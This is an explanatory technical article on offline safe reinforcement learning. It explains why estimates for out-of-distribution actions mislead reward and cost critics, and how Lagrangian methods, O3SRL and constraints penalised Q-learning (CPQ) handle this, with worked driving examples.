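# Penalising out-of-distribution actions in offline safe reinforcement learning

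## What problem does offline safe reinforcement learning pose?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from numerical feedback called reward. It learns a policy, which is a rule that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities for several actions. Usually the program learns by acting, observing the results and adjusting its policy. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns only from a fixed dataset of past decisions and their results. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second kind of feedback, a cost that records harm or danger, and aims for a policy that earns high reward while keeping the cost below a limit.

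Offline safe reinforcement learning combines offline and safe reinforcement learning. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give self-driving cars and industrial control as settings that call for it, since collecting new data there is costly or dangerous. Training carries no physical risk because the program never interacts with the real system. The risk comes when the trained policy first runs on that system, since nobody has yet seen it act.

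### A driving log with collisions in it

In the driving simulator MetaDrive, for example, a program reads a state at each step and then picks an action, which sets the car's speed and steering. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) describes the state as a list of numbers covering the car's own motion, its route and what its laser sensor detects nearby. The program earns reward for reaching markers along the route. A step has a cost of 1 if the car collides with something or leaves the road, and 0 otherwise. One drive from start to finish is called an episode, and the record of it is called a trajectory.

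A dataset is a collection of such records. One of the MetaDrive datasets in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) holds 1,000 trajectories of up to 1,000 steps. Each state consists of 261 numbers and each action of two. Speeding also adds to the cost, and the highest total cost of any trajectory is 50. The simulated drivers vary in aggressiveness by design, so that the trajectories strike different balances between reward and cost.

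Each line of the log records the state s, the action a, the reward r, the cost c and the next state s′. The combined behaviour of the drivers who produced the log is called the behaviour policy, written π_β. The learner sees only what the drivers did and does not know the rules they followed.

### What counts as safe

The standard model for this task is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, a reward function, a cost function, a distribution of starting states and a discount factor γ. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks whatever lies further in the future. For a policy π, the expected discounted reward and cost are

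R(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

and the objective of Xu and colleagues is to maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ l.

The number l therefore limits discounted cost. Benchmarks more often add up cost over a whole episode without discounting, and *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the limit on that total as κ. The two totals can differ a good deal. If a car has a 1 per cent chance of incurring a cost of 1 at each of 1,000 steps, its expected episode cost is 10, but its expected discounted cost with γ = 0.99 is only about 1, so a limit of κ = 10 corresponds to roughly l = 1. A collision at step 500 adds 1 to the episode cost but less than 0.01 to the discounted cost measured from the start.

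Both limits apply to an average over episodes. A policy that drives nine times without incident and has ten collisions on the tenth drive averages one collision per drive, so it meets a limit of one. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) object in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* that any positive limit on expected cost leaves some chance of a violation, which they consider unacceptable in safety-critical industrial use. The alternative is a limit that holds at every step. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) set out seven formulations in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In the strict ones, the cost at each step must stay within its bound with probability 1, which they note usually lowers reward.

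Whether to limit the total or each step depends on the harm. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. Only the total energy used matters there, because no single step is unsafe on its own. A speed limit, by contrast, must hold at every step. Wachi and colleagues turn a limit on the total that must hold with certainty into a step-by-step limit that changes with time. They track the unspent budget and require each step to use no more than what remains.

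Collisions seem to call for the strict version. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts the condition C(π) = 0, which rules out every violation because costs are never negative. But Zheng and colleagues point out that a learned estimate of cost will hardly ever equal exactly zero, so a literal test for zero rejects almost every policy. In some states, there is also no safe policy, as when a car is already moving too fast to stop before a wall. Zheng and colleagues handle both problems with reachability analysis, a technique from control theory. Most earlier offline work, including that of Xu and colleagues, limited expected cost instead.

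### Two critics and how they learn

To improve a policy, the learner needs to estimate an action's long-term reward and cost. It does this with two learned functions, usually neural networks. The reward critic Q_r(s, a) estimates the discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy π from then on. The cost critic Q_c(s, a) estimates the discounted cost in the same way. The average of an exact cost critic over starting states and the policy's first actions would equal C(π), so a threshold l on the critic has the same scale as the limit in the objective.

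The log does not contain these long-run totals for a new policy, because the new policy has never driven. The critics learn instead from a requirement of consistency between one step and the next. For each line of the log, the Bellman backup moves the estimate towards the immediate outcome plus the discounted estimate at the next state:

Q_r(s, a) ← r + γ E[ Q_r(s′, a′) ], with a′ drawn from π in state s′

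Q_c(s, a) ← c + γ E[ Q_c(s′, a′) ], with a′ drawn from π in state s′

Suppose a swerve at s′ causes an immediate collision and no cost afterwards, so that Q_c(s′, a′) = 1. If the policy would swerve there, the backup gives the harmless-looking action one step earlier a cost of 0.99, and the action before that about 0.98. Repeating the backup over the whole log raises the estimated cost of the decisions that led to the collision. The policy then learns to prefer actions with high Q_r and acceptable Q_c.

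### The action that the log does not contain

All five entries in a logged line, including the next state s′, are observations. The next action a′ comes instead from the policy under training, because the purpose is to evaluate that policy rather than the drivers who made the log. The drivers may never have taken a′ in a state like s′. An action that the behaviour policy rarely or never took in a given state is called out of distribution (OOD), and the critic's network has to extrapolate its value from little or no data on that action.

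Suppose a driver in the log keeps to the lane at s, with reward 1 and cost 0, and arrives at s′ behind a lorry. The policy under training proposes to overtake on the hard shoulder, which no driver in the log did. The true long-run values of that manoeuvre are 40 for reward and 3 for cost, but the critics estimate 60 and 0.2. With γ = 0.99, the backup sets the reward estimate for keeping to the lane at s to 60.4 instead of the correct 40.6, and the cost estimate to about 0.2 instead of 2.97. The error about an action that nobody took has now spread to the estimates for an ordinary action that the log does contain.

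Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error. They trace it to distribution shift, the mismatch between the states and actions that the current policy would visit and those in the dataset. In online learning, the error tends to correct itself because the policy tries the overrated action, gets a worse outcome than predicted, and the new data lower the estimate. In offline learning, the policy never tries the action, so no new data correct the estimate.

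Their experiments on a simulated one-legged robot isolate the effect well. In one, two copies of the same learning algorithm trained at the same time on the same data, but only one copy chose the actions that produced the data. The other copy did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, all the data came from a trained expert, but the learner still drifted to actions the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged.

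*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) reports that more data did not fix this problem in tests with expert data from a simulated running robot. The estimated values became enormous while the actual returns were negative, and larger datasets did not close the gap. The paper's analysis explains why. After a round of backups, the error of an estimate is at most the new error from that round plus γ times the worst error, over all next actions, from the round before. Training never directly reduces the new error on unseen actions. If that error stays at some level δ, the bound adds up to δ/(1 − γ), or 100 times δ when γ is 0.99. This is a worst case, and neither of these two papers involved a cost, but the cost critic learns from a backup of the same form, so it has the same weakness.

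### Why the two critics fail in different directions

When a network extrapolates to an action that is not in its training data, its estimate may be too high or too low, with no systematic tendency towards either. The bias comes from how the learner uses these estimates.

The learner chooses the action with the highest estimated reward. When many actions have noisy estimates, the highest estimate tends to be highest partly because its error is positive, so on average it overstates the chosen action's reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how maximisation selects the optimistic error and the backup then spreads it to other estimates.

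The learner accepts an action only if its estimated long-run cost is within a threshold l. Suppose 100 unseen actions each have a true long-run cost of 1.5, the threshold is l = 1, and the cost critic's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. About 16 of the actions pass, even though all of them are over the limit, and their estimated costs average about 0.74, half the true figure. The policy then chooses among those 16 by estimated reward. An unseen action is therefore most likely to be chosen when the critics overestimate its reward and underestimate its cost, even if neither critic is biased over the actions as a whole. Rejecting a harmless action because its cost estimate is too high loses reward but does not cause a collision.

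The bias gets worse if the learner also actively minimises cost. Many safe methods do this through a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on cost that rises while the policy exceeds its limit. Minimising over noisy estimates favours those that are too low, just as maximising favours those that are too high. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the estimates of two established methods with true costs measured over 1,000 episodes, and found consistent underestimation across several environments. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found the same in a third method, together with frequent violations of the limit. All three methods could still collect new data. It seems reasonable to expect the offline case to be at least as bad, since unseen actions make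 the noise larger and no new data can correct the estimates. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) does name cost underestimation as a problem of offline datasets.

The reward and cost critics also differ in how much error they can tolerate. Adding 20 to every reward estimate in a state leaves the order of the actions unchanged, but subtracting 1 from every cost estimate when l = 1 admits actions with a true cost of up to 2. Wu and colleagues make this point about the Lagrange multiplier update, which compares cost with an absolute limit, and it holds for any threshold test. However, errors on unseen actions vary from one action to the next, so they disrupt the order of the reward estimates too.

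Caution therefore requires adjusting reward and cost estimates in opposite directions. Xu and colleagues train two reward critics and use the smaller estimate, a common guard against overestimation, but they don't do this for the cost critic because taking the minimum would underestimate cost. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) gives the general rule for unsafe and unseen actions, which is to correct reward estimates downwards and cost estimates upwards.

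### Three general remedies

Offline reinforcement learning had methods for handling extrapolation error before anyone applied them to cost. The oldest approach keeps the policy close to the behaviour policy, so that the backup rarely involves an unfamiliar action. Fujimoto and colleagues generate candidate actions that resemble the logged ones, while Kumar and colleagues allow any action that the behaviour policy takes with more than a minimum probability. Pessimistic methods restrict the policy less but make unfamiliar actions look worse. Conservative Q-learning (CQL, 2020), for example, lowers the reward estimates of actions that the policy proposes and raises those of actions in the dataset. In-sample learning trains the critics only on actions in the dataset, so that no backup needs a value for an unseen one. Zheng and colleagues do this with expectile regression, a form of curve fitting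 that weights overestimates and underestimates differently. Constraints penalised Q-learning (CPQ), by Xu and colleagues, applies pessimism to the cost critic by raising the estimated cost of unseen actions until they fail the safety test.

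## Why is staying close to the data not enough?

The obvious way to learn a safe policy from logged data is to keep it close to the behaviour policy and limit its cost with a Lagrange multiplier. Xu and colleagues call this combination the naive approach and designed CPQ to replace it.

The learner trains Q_r and Q_c with ordinary Bellman backups and then looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[ Q_r(s, a) ]

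subject to E[ Q_c(s, a) ] ≤ l and D(π, π_β) ≤ ξ

The states s come from the dataset and the actions a from the policy π. D is a divergence, a number that measures how much two probability distributions differ, and ξ is a small bound on it. Each constraint gets its own multiplier, which turns the problem into a single objective:

E[ Q_r ] − λ₁( E[ Q_c ] − l ) − λ₂( D(π, π_β) − ξ )

Training alternates between updating the policy to raise this objective and adjusting the multipliers. Once a constraint has slack, its multiplier falls again, but never below zero.

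BEAR-Lagrangian has this form because it adds a cost multiplier to BEAR, the method of Kumar and colleagues, which already had a multiplier for divergence. BCQ-Lagrangian adds a cost multiplier to BCQ, the method of Fujimoto and colleagues. BCQ stays near the data through its choice of candidate actions and, as *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes, has no divergence penalty.

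### When the two constraints conflict

Suppose a route has two stretches separated by a red light, where every driver stops. Half of the logged data comes from cautious drivers, who earn a reward of 10 on each stretch at no cost. The other half comes from fast drivers, who earn 20 on each stretch. Driving fast has no cost on the first stretch, which is an open road, but has an expected cost of 4 on the second, which includes a blind junction. The cost limit is l = 1, and discounting is small enough to ignore.

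| Policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the whole log | 30 | 2 |
| Imitate only the cautious drivers | 20 | 0 |
| Drive fast on the open road, slowly at the junction | 30 | 0 |

A policy that speeds through the junction with probability p has an expected cost of 4p, so it meets the cost limit of 1 only if p ≤ 0.25. In the log, p is 0.5. A common measure of divergence from the logged behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages log( π(a|s) / π_β(a|s) ) over the policy's actions. Lowering p to 0.25 gives a KL divergence of 0.13. If the divergence limit ξ is 0.05, p cannot fall below about 0.34, where the expected cost is still 1.37, so no policy satisfies both constraints.

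Xu and colleagues describe this conflict. A policy that matches the density of mixed data reproduces its unsafe actions along with the safe ones. Throwing out the unsafe drivers' data removes the conflict, but it also removes the evidence that driving fast on the open road is safe, and the reward falls to 20. Xu and colleagues argue that a good learner should instead join safe segments from both kinds of driver, which is called stitching.

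The Bellman backup can join behaviour from different drivers in this way. Since every driver stops at the same red light, the backup values fast driving on the open road by what the current policy would do next, regardless of what the fast drivers did at the junction. This depends on the drivers having states in common. If the fast drivers had always entered the junction at full speed, the log would contain no example of a car slowing down from that state, and the critics would have to extrapolate.

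When no policy satisfies both constraints, at least one multiplier is rising at every step, and the reward term has less and less influence on the policy. Xu and colleagues saw something like this in BEAR-Lagrangian, whose two multipliers rose alternately until they weakened the effect of reward. However, I would not take this as proof that no policy could satisfy both constraints.

BCQ-Lagrangian's learning curves also oscillated, although BCQ has no divergence constraint that could conflict with the cost. *SGPC* (2026) describes severe oscillations in Lagrangian methods generally, especially as the policy nears the boundary of the safe set.

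### Density and support

The conflict depends on what "close to the data" means. Kumar and colleagues had already distinguished between matching the density of the behaviour policy and staying within its support. Their minimum-probability rule is a support constraint, which sets π(a|s) = 0 wherever π_β(a|s) is below some ε and leaves the other probabilities free. In the example, drivers took each option at the junction half the time, so the policy is allowed to slow down every time. The conflict remains only in states where every well-supported action is too costly, because the log then contains no safe option to copy.

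Kumar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a behaviour policy that acts almost at random. A policy that has to match its density will also act almost at random, even if the data are rich enough to learn a good policy from. Their error bound has one term that grows as the permitted policies reach further from the data and another that grows as the best policy falls further outside the permitted set. Raising ε reduces the first term and can increase the second. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise reports the argument that support matching avoids OOD actions without copying poor behaviour.

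The argument of Xu and colleagues is therefore weak against a true support constraint. But such a constraint is hard to enforce, because the learner does not know π_β and a continuous action such as a steering angle hardly ever occurs twice. BEAR instead uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two samples of actions by their average similarity within and between samples, as defined by a function called a kernel. With unlimited samples and the kernels BEAR uses, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so it is a density measure. Kumar and colleagues rely on simulations in which MMD computed from a few samples behaves roughly like a support constraint.

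The evidence for this substitute is mixed. In their tests, MMD beat KL divergence on data from a half-trained policy. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which builds on BEAR, calls the justification largely empirical and reports numerical instability on some narrower datasets. *BRAC+* (2021) found that KL generally did better than MMD across six simulated robot datasets. The gap was largest on data from both a mediocre policy and an expert one, where MMD gave OOD actions a low penalty.

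For example, suppose half the drivers in the log steer one unit left around an obstacle and half steer one unit right. With a Gaussian kernel of width 2, the squared MMD between the log and a policy that always steers right is 0.20, but it is only 0.04 for a policy that drives straight into the obstacle. With a width of 0.5, the order reverses, with 0.50 for steering right and 1.23 for driving straight. Mixed data are normal in offline safe learning, so BEAR-Lagrangian is a poor test of what a real support constraint could do.

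### How a biased cost estimate misleads the multiplier

Even a perfect support constraint leaves the learner to decide which supported actions are safe, and for that it needs a cost estimate. The usual multiplier update is

λ ← max( 0, λ + η( Ĉ − l ) )

where Ĉ is the estimated cost of the current policy and η is a step size. In online learning, Ĉ can come from fresh episodes. Offline, it comes from the cost critic.

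Suppose the cost limit l is 1 and the critic underestimates cost by 0.7. A policy with a true cost of 1.5 then has an estimated cost of 0.8, so the multiplier falls even though the policy is over the limit. If training settles with the estimate at the limit, the true cost is 1.7. With an overestimate of 0.7, training would settle at a true cost of 0.3, giving up reward unnecessarily. With an overestimate of 1.2, even a policy with zero true cost appears to break the limit, and the multiplier grows without end. With a tighter limit, a smaller overestimate has the same effect.

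Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give this bias as a reason to abandon multiplier updates in the offline setting. They add that changing the limit after training requires retraining. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* found both kinds of failure in one method, BEAR-Lagrangian. It reports normalised cost, which is the measured episode cost divided by the limit κ, so values up to 1 count as safe. It also reports normalised reward, scaled so that the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task are 0 and 1. BEAR-Lagrangian averaged a normalised cost of 2.91 on a group of simulated robot tasks. On the MetaDrive tasks, its normalised cost was safe at 0.30, but its normalised reward was only 0.01. The benchmark's Lagrangian methods used a PID controller, which also responds to the size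 and trend of the current violation. This can damp oscillations, but it cannot remove a bias from the estimate the controller receives.

### Choosing the multiplier by online optimisation

The best recent case for Lagrangian methods is O3SRL, which Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues built around an ordinary offline learner (*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). "Online" means that O3SRL chooses the multiplier round by round, still without interacting with the environment.

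O3SRL folds the cost into the reward. For a given multiplier λ, it relabels every line of the log with

r′ = r − λ( c − (1 − γ)l )

The allowance (1 − γ)l, paid at every step and discounted, adds up to l, so the total of r′ equals the Lagrangian objective. Each round then has three steps:

1. Relabel the log with the current λ.
2. Run an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the relabelled log to obtain a policy.
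3. Update λ with a no-regret algorithm, one whose average result approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

After T rounds, the method returns the average of the policies and the average of the multipliers. Chemingui and colleagues prove that this pair is an approximate equilibrium, meaning that no other mix of policies would raise the objective by more than a small error, and no other multiplier in the permitted range would lower it by more than the same error. This error is the offline learner's shortfall plus the average regret of the multiplier updates.

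Updating λ over a continuous range would require off-policy evaluation, which means estimating a new policy's cost from old data. An earlier method by Le, Voloshin and Yue needed four such evaluations per round, by the count of Chemingui and colleagues, and errors can build up over the rounds. O3SRL avoids them by allowing only K values of λ and treating the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the result only for the one it picked. The bandit algorithm, EXP3, shifts probability towards multipliers under which the policy's combined value is low. With n logged transitions, the error of this version is of the order

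(offline learner's error) + √(K/T) + 1/K

With good coverage the learner's error shrinks as 1/√n, and if K grows as the cube root of T, the rest shrinks as 1/T^(1/3).

O3SRL's proof assumes that the offline learner returns an unbiased estimate of its policy's value. Offline critics are prone to bias, so O3SRL moves the evaluation problem into the learner without solving it. The tested program also departs from the theorem by making only 10 gradient updates per round instead of training to convergence, and by returning the last policy instead of the average.

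O3SRL still works well. On eight simulated robot tasks with a strict cost limit of κ = 5, it was the only one of nine methods, including CPQ, whose average cost stayed within the limit on every task. BEAR-Lagrangian stayed within the limit on only one task, where it earned almost no reward, and its cost on the other seven was 7 to 30 times the limit. On seven further tasks with κ = 10, O3SRL stayed within the limit on six, and its cost on the other was 1.31 times the limit.

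This result counts against a broad reading of the conflict argument. The offline learner in the main tests was TD3+BC, which penalises a policy for departing from the logged actions, so O3SRL combines a multiplier with closeness to the data, as the naive approach does. But O3SRL's penalty has a fixed strength, with no second multiplier that rises to enforce closeness, and a large enough cost can outweigh the penalty.

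The average cost can be below the limit even when some policies exceed it. On one drone task, the mean cost over three training runs was 0.68, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Because costs can't be negative, these figures are possible only if two of the policies had costs near zero and the third had a cost of about 2, roughly twice the limit.

The cost also depends on the range of multipliers and the number of updates per round. The definition of the equilibrium implies that the cost can exceed the limit by at most the error divided by C − λ̄, where C is the largest multiplier allowed and λ̄ is the average multiplier. The guarantee therefore weakens as λ̄ approaches C. On another drone task, the cost was 13.32 with C = 2, 0.23 with C = 5 and 0.00 with C = 10, while the reward fell from 0.79 to 0.49 to 0.37. Making 100 updates per round instead of 10 raised the cost on that task to 4.87.

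Chemingui and colleagues also trained policies on it with five fixed multipliers. At κ = 5, the three smallest broke the limit, and the second largest gave a reward of 0.47 with zero cost, close to O3SRL's 0.49. At κ = 40, adapting the multiplier helped more, giving a reward of 0.65 compared with 0.52 for the best safe fixed multiplier. They object that choosing a fixed multiplier would normally require testing policies in the environment. The same objection applies to C and to the number of updates per round, since a developer who has only the log cannot tell which settings produce a safe policy.

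## How does constraints penalised Q-learning work?

CPQ drops the naive approach's divergence limit and cost multiplier. It keeps only the test Q_c(s, a) ≤ l and trains the cost critic to estimate costs above l for OOD actions. The test then removes both actions known from the log to be costly and actions for which the log contains no evidence.

Xu and colleagues first train a detector for OOD actions and then keep it fixed. Each later training step draws a batch of lines from the log and updates a cost critic, two reward critics and the policy.

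### Detecting an unfamiliar action

The detector is a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), a pair of neural networks that learn to compress data and restore it. The encoder takes a state and an action and produces a normal distribution over short codes z, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The decoder takes the state and a code drawn from that distribution and tries to reproduce the action. Training on the log maximises

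E[ log p(a|s, z) ] − β D_KL( q(z|s, a) ‖ N(0, 1) )

where q is the encoder's distribution and p the decoder's. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the codes of logged actions close to the standard normal distribution N(0, 1), and β sets the weight of that requirement.

The trained encoder can process any action, including one that no driver took. For a code with a single component, the KL divergence is

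D_KL = ½( μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ² )

and CPQ flags the action as OOD when this number is at least d. Suppose d = 1. A gentle steering correction with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.8 has a divergence of 0.17, so it counts as familiar. A sharp swerve with μ = 3 and the same σ has a divergence of 4.54, so CPQ flags it. When the code has several components, their divergences add up.

BCQ and BEAR also train a CVAE, but they use it to generate actions or to measure divergence from the behaviour policy. CPQ uses only the encoder, to detect which of the actions the policy has already proposed are OOD. This is easier because CPQ never has to construct a distribution of OOD actions.

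The argument for the detector is that an action is likely under the behaviour policy if its code is likely under N(0, 1). The KL divergence measures the code's likelihood only loosely, because it also grows when the encoder's distribution is narrow. A code with μ = 0 and σ = 0.1 is centred on the most likely point of N(0, 1), but its divergence is 1.81 and CPQ would flag the action. A code with μ = 1.4 and σ = 1 is centred further from that point but has a divergence of only 0.98.

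A more basic weakness is that training shapes only the codes of logged actions. The objective doesn't make the codes of unlogged actions unusual, so the detector has to extrapolate, just as the critics do. In the worst case, the encoder learns to ignore the action, a well-known failure of these models called posterior collapse. Every action then has a divergence near zero, so CPQ flags none of them.

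According to the October 2021 version of the paper, Xu and colleagues chose the threshold d by computing the divergence of all the logged actions and trying the 50th, 75th and 99th percentiles. The 75th gave the best policies, while the 50th was too strict and the 99th too tolerant.

At the 75th percentile, a quarter of the logged actions fail the test, so even a policy that copied the drivers perfectly would have about a quarter of its actions flagged. This fits the experiments by Xu and colleagues, where CPQ's cost was sometimes below the limit. They attribute this to the detector flagging in-distribution actions and suggest more advanced detectors as future work. They needed a simulator to compare the percentiles, so the earlier objection to O3SRL's settings also applies to d.

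### Raising the cost of flagged actions

At each state in the batch, CPQ samples n actions from the current policy and keeps those that the detector flags. Writing ã for a flagged action, the cost critic minimises

E[ ( Q_c(s, a) − c − γ E[ Q_c(s′, a′) ] )² ] − α E[ Q_c(s, ã) ]

The squared term is the ordinary Bellman error on the logged data. The last term has a minus sign, so minimising the expression raises the estimated cost of flagged actions. If the detector flags none of the n actions at a state, only the Bellman error remains.

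Xu and colleagues argue that, with a suitable α, the cost estimates rise only for OOD actions, because the squared term pulls the estimates for logged actions back to their proper values. In practice, the estimates for some logged actions rise too, because a neural network shares its parameters between similar actions and the backup carries inflated costs to earlier steps.

CPQ penalises only actions that the policy currently proposes. Xu and colleagues reason that because the policy is trained to maximise reward, it's enough to keep the policy's own actions within the data. An unseen action with a wrongly low cost estimate therefore keeps that estimate until the policy starts to propose it. CPQ then samples the action, flags it and raises its estimated cost, and the policy moves away from it. Once the policy stops proposing the action, CPQ no longer penalises it, so later updates to the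 shared network may lower the estimate and lead the policy to propose the action again.

### How α adjusts itself

With a fixed α, it is unclear how far the costs of flagged actions will rise. In a table with one entry per state and action, an action that never occurs in the log has no squared error to limit its entry, so the entry would rise without end. If α is small, a flagged action's cost may rise too slowly to pass the threshold before the policy exploits the action.

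Xu and colleagues avoid choosing α by hand. They set a target l_c for the average cost of flagged actions and solve

min over Q_c, max over α ≥ 0:  (Bellman error)² − α( E[ Q_c(s, ã) ] − l_c )

α grows while the average is below l_c, which strengthens the push, and shrinks once the average exceeds l_c. The paper sets l_c to 1.5 times l in all its tasks, so a threshold of l = 10 gives a target of 15.

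This makes α a Lagrange multiplier. A biased cost estimate led to wrong updates of the multiplier in the naive approach, but it cannot do so here, because α controls the estimate itself. The learner can compute the average of Q_c over flagged actions directly, without knowing their true cost.

The target exceeds l so that a flagged action fails the test by a margin. This margin is half of l, however large the critic's errors are, so it falls from 5 when l = 10 to 0.5 when l = 1. When l = 0, the target is also 0. Any non-negative cost estimate already meets that target, so the penalty never starts, which makes CPQ with this tuning rule unsuitable for a limit of zero cost.

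A target for the average also doesn't ensure that every flagged action fails the cost test. If two flagged actions have estimated costs of 27 and 3, their average is 15 and α stops growing, but the second action still passes when l = 10.

The pseudocode assigns a flagged cost of 0 to any state where the detector flags nothing. This is harmless in the loss with a fixed α, but if the automatic rule includes those zeros in its average, it understates the cost of the actions that the detector did flag. If only one state in four has a flagged action, for example, the batch average reaches 15 only when the average cost of the flagged actions reaches 60. The penalty would therefore become harsher as the policy chooses fewer OOD actions. An implementation can avoid this by averaging over flagged actions alone.

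### Masking the reward backup

The second part of CPQ uses the cost critic to decide which future rewards count:

Q_r(s, a) ← r + γ E[ 1( Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ l ) Q_r(s′, a′) ], with a′ drawn from π in state s′

The indicator 1(·) equals 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise, so an action contributes its full reward estimate if it meets the condition and nothing if it doesn't.

This step is necessary because the backup spreads an overestimate to the values of earlier actions, as in the hard-shoulder example. If the manoeuvre were forbidden only when the policy chooses its action, the value of keeping to the lane would still be inflated.

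The mask also discourages the policy from entering states where every action it proposes fails the test. If an action leads to such a state s′, its backup is r alone, as though the episode ended there. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, a drive that can continue indefinitely is worth 10. An action that leads straight into such a state is worth 1, the action before it 1.9 and the one before that 2.71. These lower values favour turning off earlier, even if each action along the way passes the test.

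Setting a masked action's value to zero is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative, as Xu and colleagues assume. If rewards can be negative, an unsafe action might have a true long-run reward of −5. Masking it would raise its value to 0 and make it look better than a safe action with a value of −2. To prevent this, a developer would have to shift the rewards or give masked actions a lower value.

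The twin reward critics also help here because the backup uses the lower of their two estimates. If the estimates for the next action are 12 and 8, the backup uses 8. This reduces the value assigned to an unseen action when the estimates differ, even before the mask is applied. The equivalent precaution for cost would be to train two cost critics and use the larger estimate.

### An example with three actions

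Suppose a logged line has reward r = 1, the discount factor is γ = 0.9 and the threshold is l = 10. Three actions are available at the next state:

| Next action | In the log? | Q_r | Q_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 5 | 4 |
| B | Yes | 9 | 14 |
| C | No | 12 | 3 |

The estimates for A and B are accurate. The critics have misjudged C, which looks both the most rewarding and the cheapest.

Without a mask, the policy takes C and the backup is 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8. Adding only the mask doesn't change this, because C's estimated cost of 3 is well below the threshold. The mask removes only B, which was already known from the log to be dangerous.

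Suppose the detector flags C and the penalty raises its cost to the target of 15. Both B and C then fail the cost constraint, so only A still has any value. Once the policy has moved to A, the backup is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5.

CPQ has not learned anything new about C. C's true cost might be 3 after all, in which case CPQ gives up reward for no gain in safety. Xu and colleagues accept this loss because they can't tell from the log whether an unseen action is good or bad.

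If the limit is loosened to l = 15, B passes with a cost of 14 and the backup rises to 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. This result requires retraining the cost critic with the target l_c moved to 22.5, which keeps C out. Without retraining, C's cost would stay at 15, C would also pass because the test allows equality, and the backup would return to 11.8.

Xu and colleagues report that CPQ works well with different values of l, and they present this as a way to derive policies for different safety requirements after the data have been collected. Changing l requires no new data, but l enters the cost critic's target, the reward backup and the policy's objective, so each new value requires another training run.

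### Training the policy

In the third part, the policy maximises the masked reward estimate over the states in the log:

maximise E[ 1( Q_c(s, a) ≤ l ) Q_r(s, a) ], with a drawn from π in state s

There is no longer a separate constraint. Unsafe actions have a value of zero, so an ordinary policy-gradient update, which shifts probability towards actions with higher values, also shifts it away from unsafe actions.

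The policy makes this shift gradually, and the backups depend on how far it has shifted. If it still chooses A, B and C with equal probability, the unmasked backup in the example is 1 + 0.9 × 26/3 = 8.8. Masking B and C lowers it to 1 + 0.9 × 5/3 = 2.5, because the mask sets their values to zero without redistributing their probability to A. The estimate reaches 5.5 only once the policy always chooses A. Until then, the reward critic undervalues states in which a good safe action exists but the policy rarely takes it.

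The policy may also get stuck. If all the actions it samples in a state fail the test, they all have a value of zero, whether they exceed the threshold by 0.1 or by 100, so the objective doesn't indicate how to change the policy.

CPQ applies the mask only during training. When the trained policy runs, its network outputs actions directly, with no check against the cost critic.

### Why CPQ does not use a multiplier on cost

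In preliminary experiments, Xu and colleagues used the cost critic, which is trained to be pessimistic about OOD actions, in the usual Lagrangian objective, Q_r − λQ_c, and found that this did not work well. They call the critic "distorted" because it probably overestimates the costs of OOD actions, and its estimates are also raised for actions near the edge of the data.

A multiplier responds to the size of a cost estimate, but the penalty changes that size so that it no longer reflects the true cost. Suppose a policy takes A 90% of the time and C 10% of the time, and their true costs are 4 and 8. The policy's true expected cost is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.4, which is within the limit of 10. If the penalty has raised C's estimate to 100, the policy's estimated cost is 13.6, which exceeds the limit. The multiplier then rises and makes every costly action less attractive, including those whose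 costs the critic estimates accurately.

The mask depends only on whether the cost critic's estimate exceeds the threshold l. When l = 10, estimates of 15 and 100 have the same effect, so overestimating the cost of an already flagged action does no further harm. The penalty also leaves the reward critics' loss unchanged, which lets the policy rank the remaining actions by reward alone. However, the mask cannot correct an inflated estimate that pushes a safe logged action over the threshold.

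The survey *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) describes CPQ as raising the cost of OOD actions so that constraining Q_c in the standard way also avoids them. This description gives the purpose of the penalty but omits the reason for the mask, which is that the standard way of constraining Q_c failed in the early experiments.

### How the penalty differs from that of CQL

The same survey presents CPQ as an extension of CQL to safe reinforcement learning. Both methods add a term to the critic's loss to make unfamiliar actions unattractive. In CQL, the term acts on reward estimates. The direct counterpart for cost would raise the estimates for every action the policy proposes and lower those for the logged actions.

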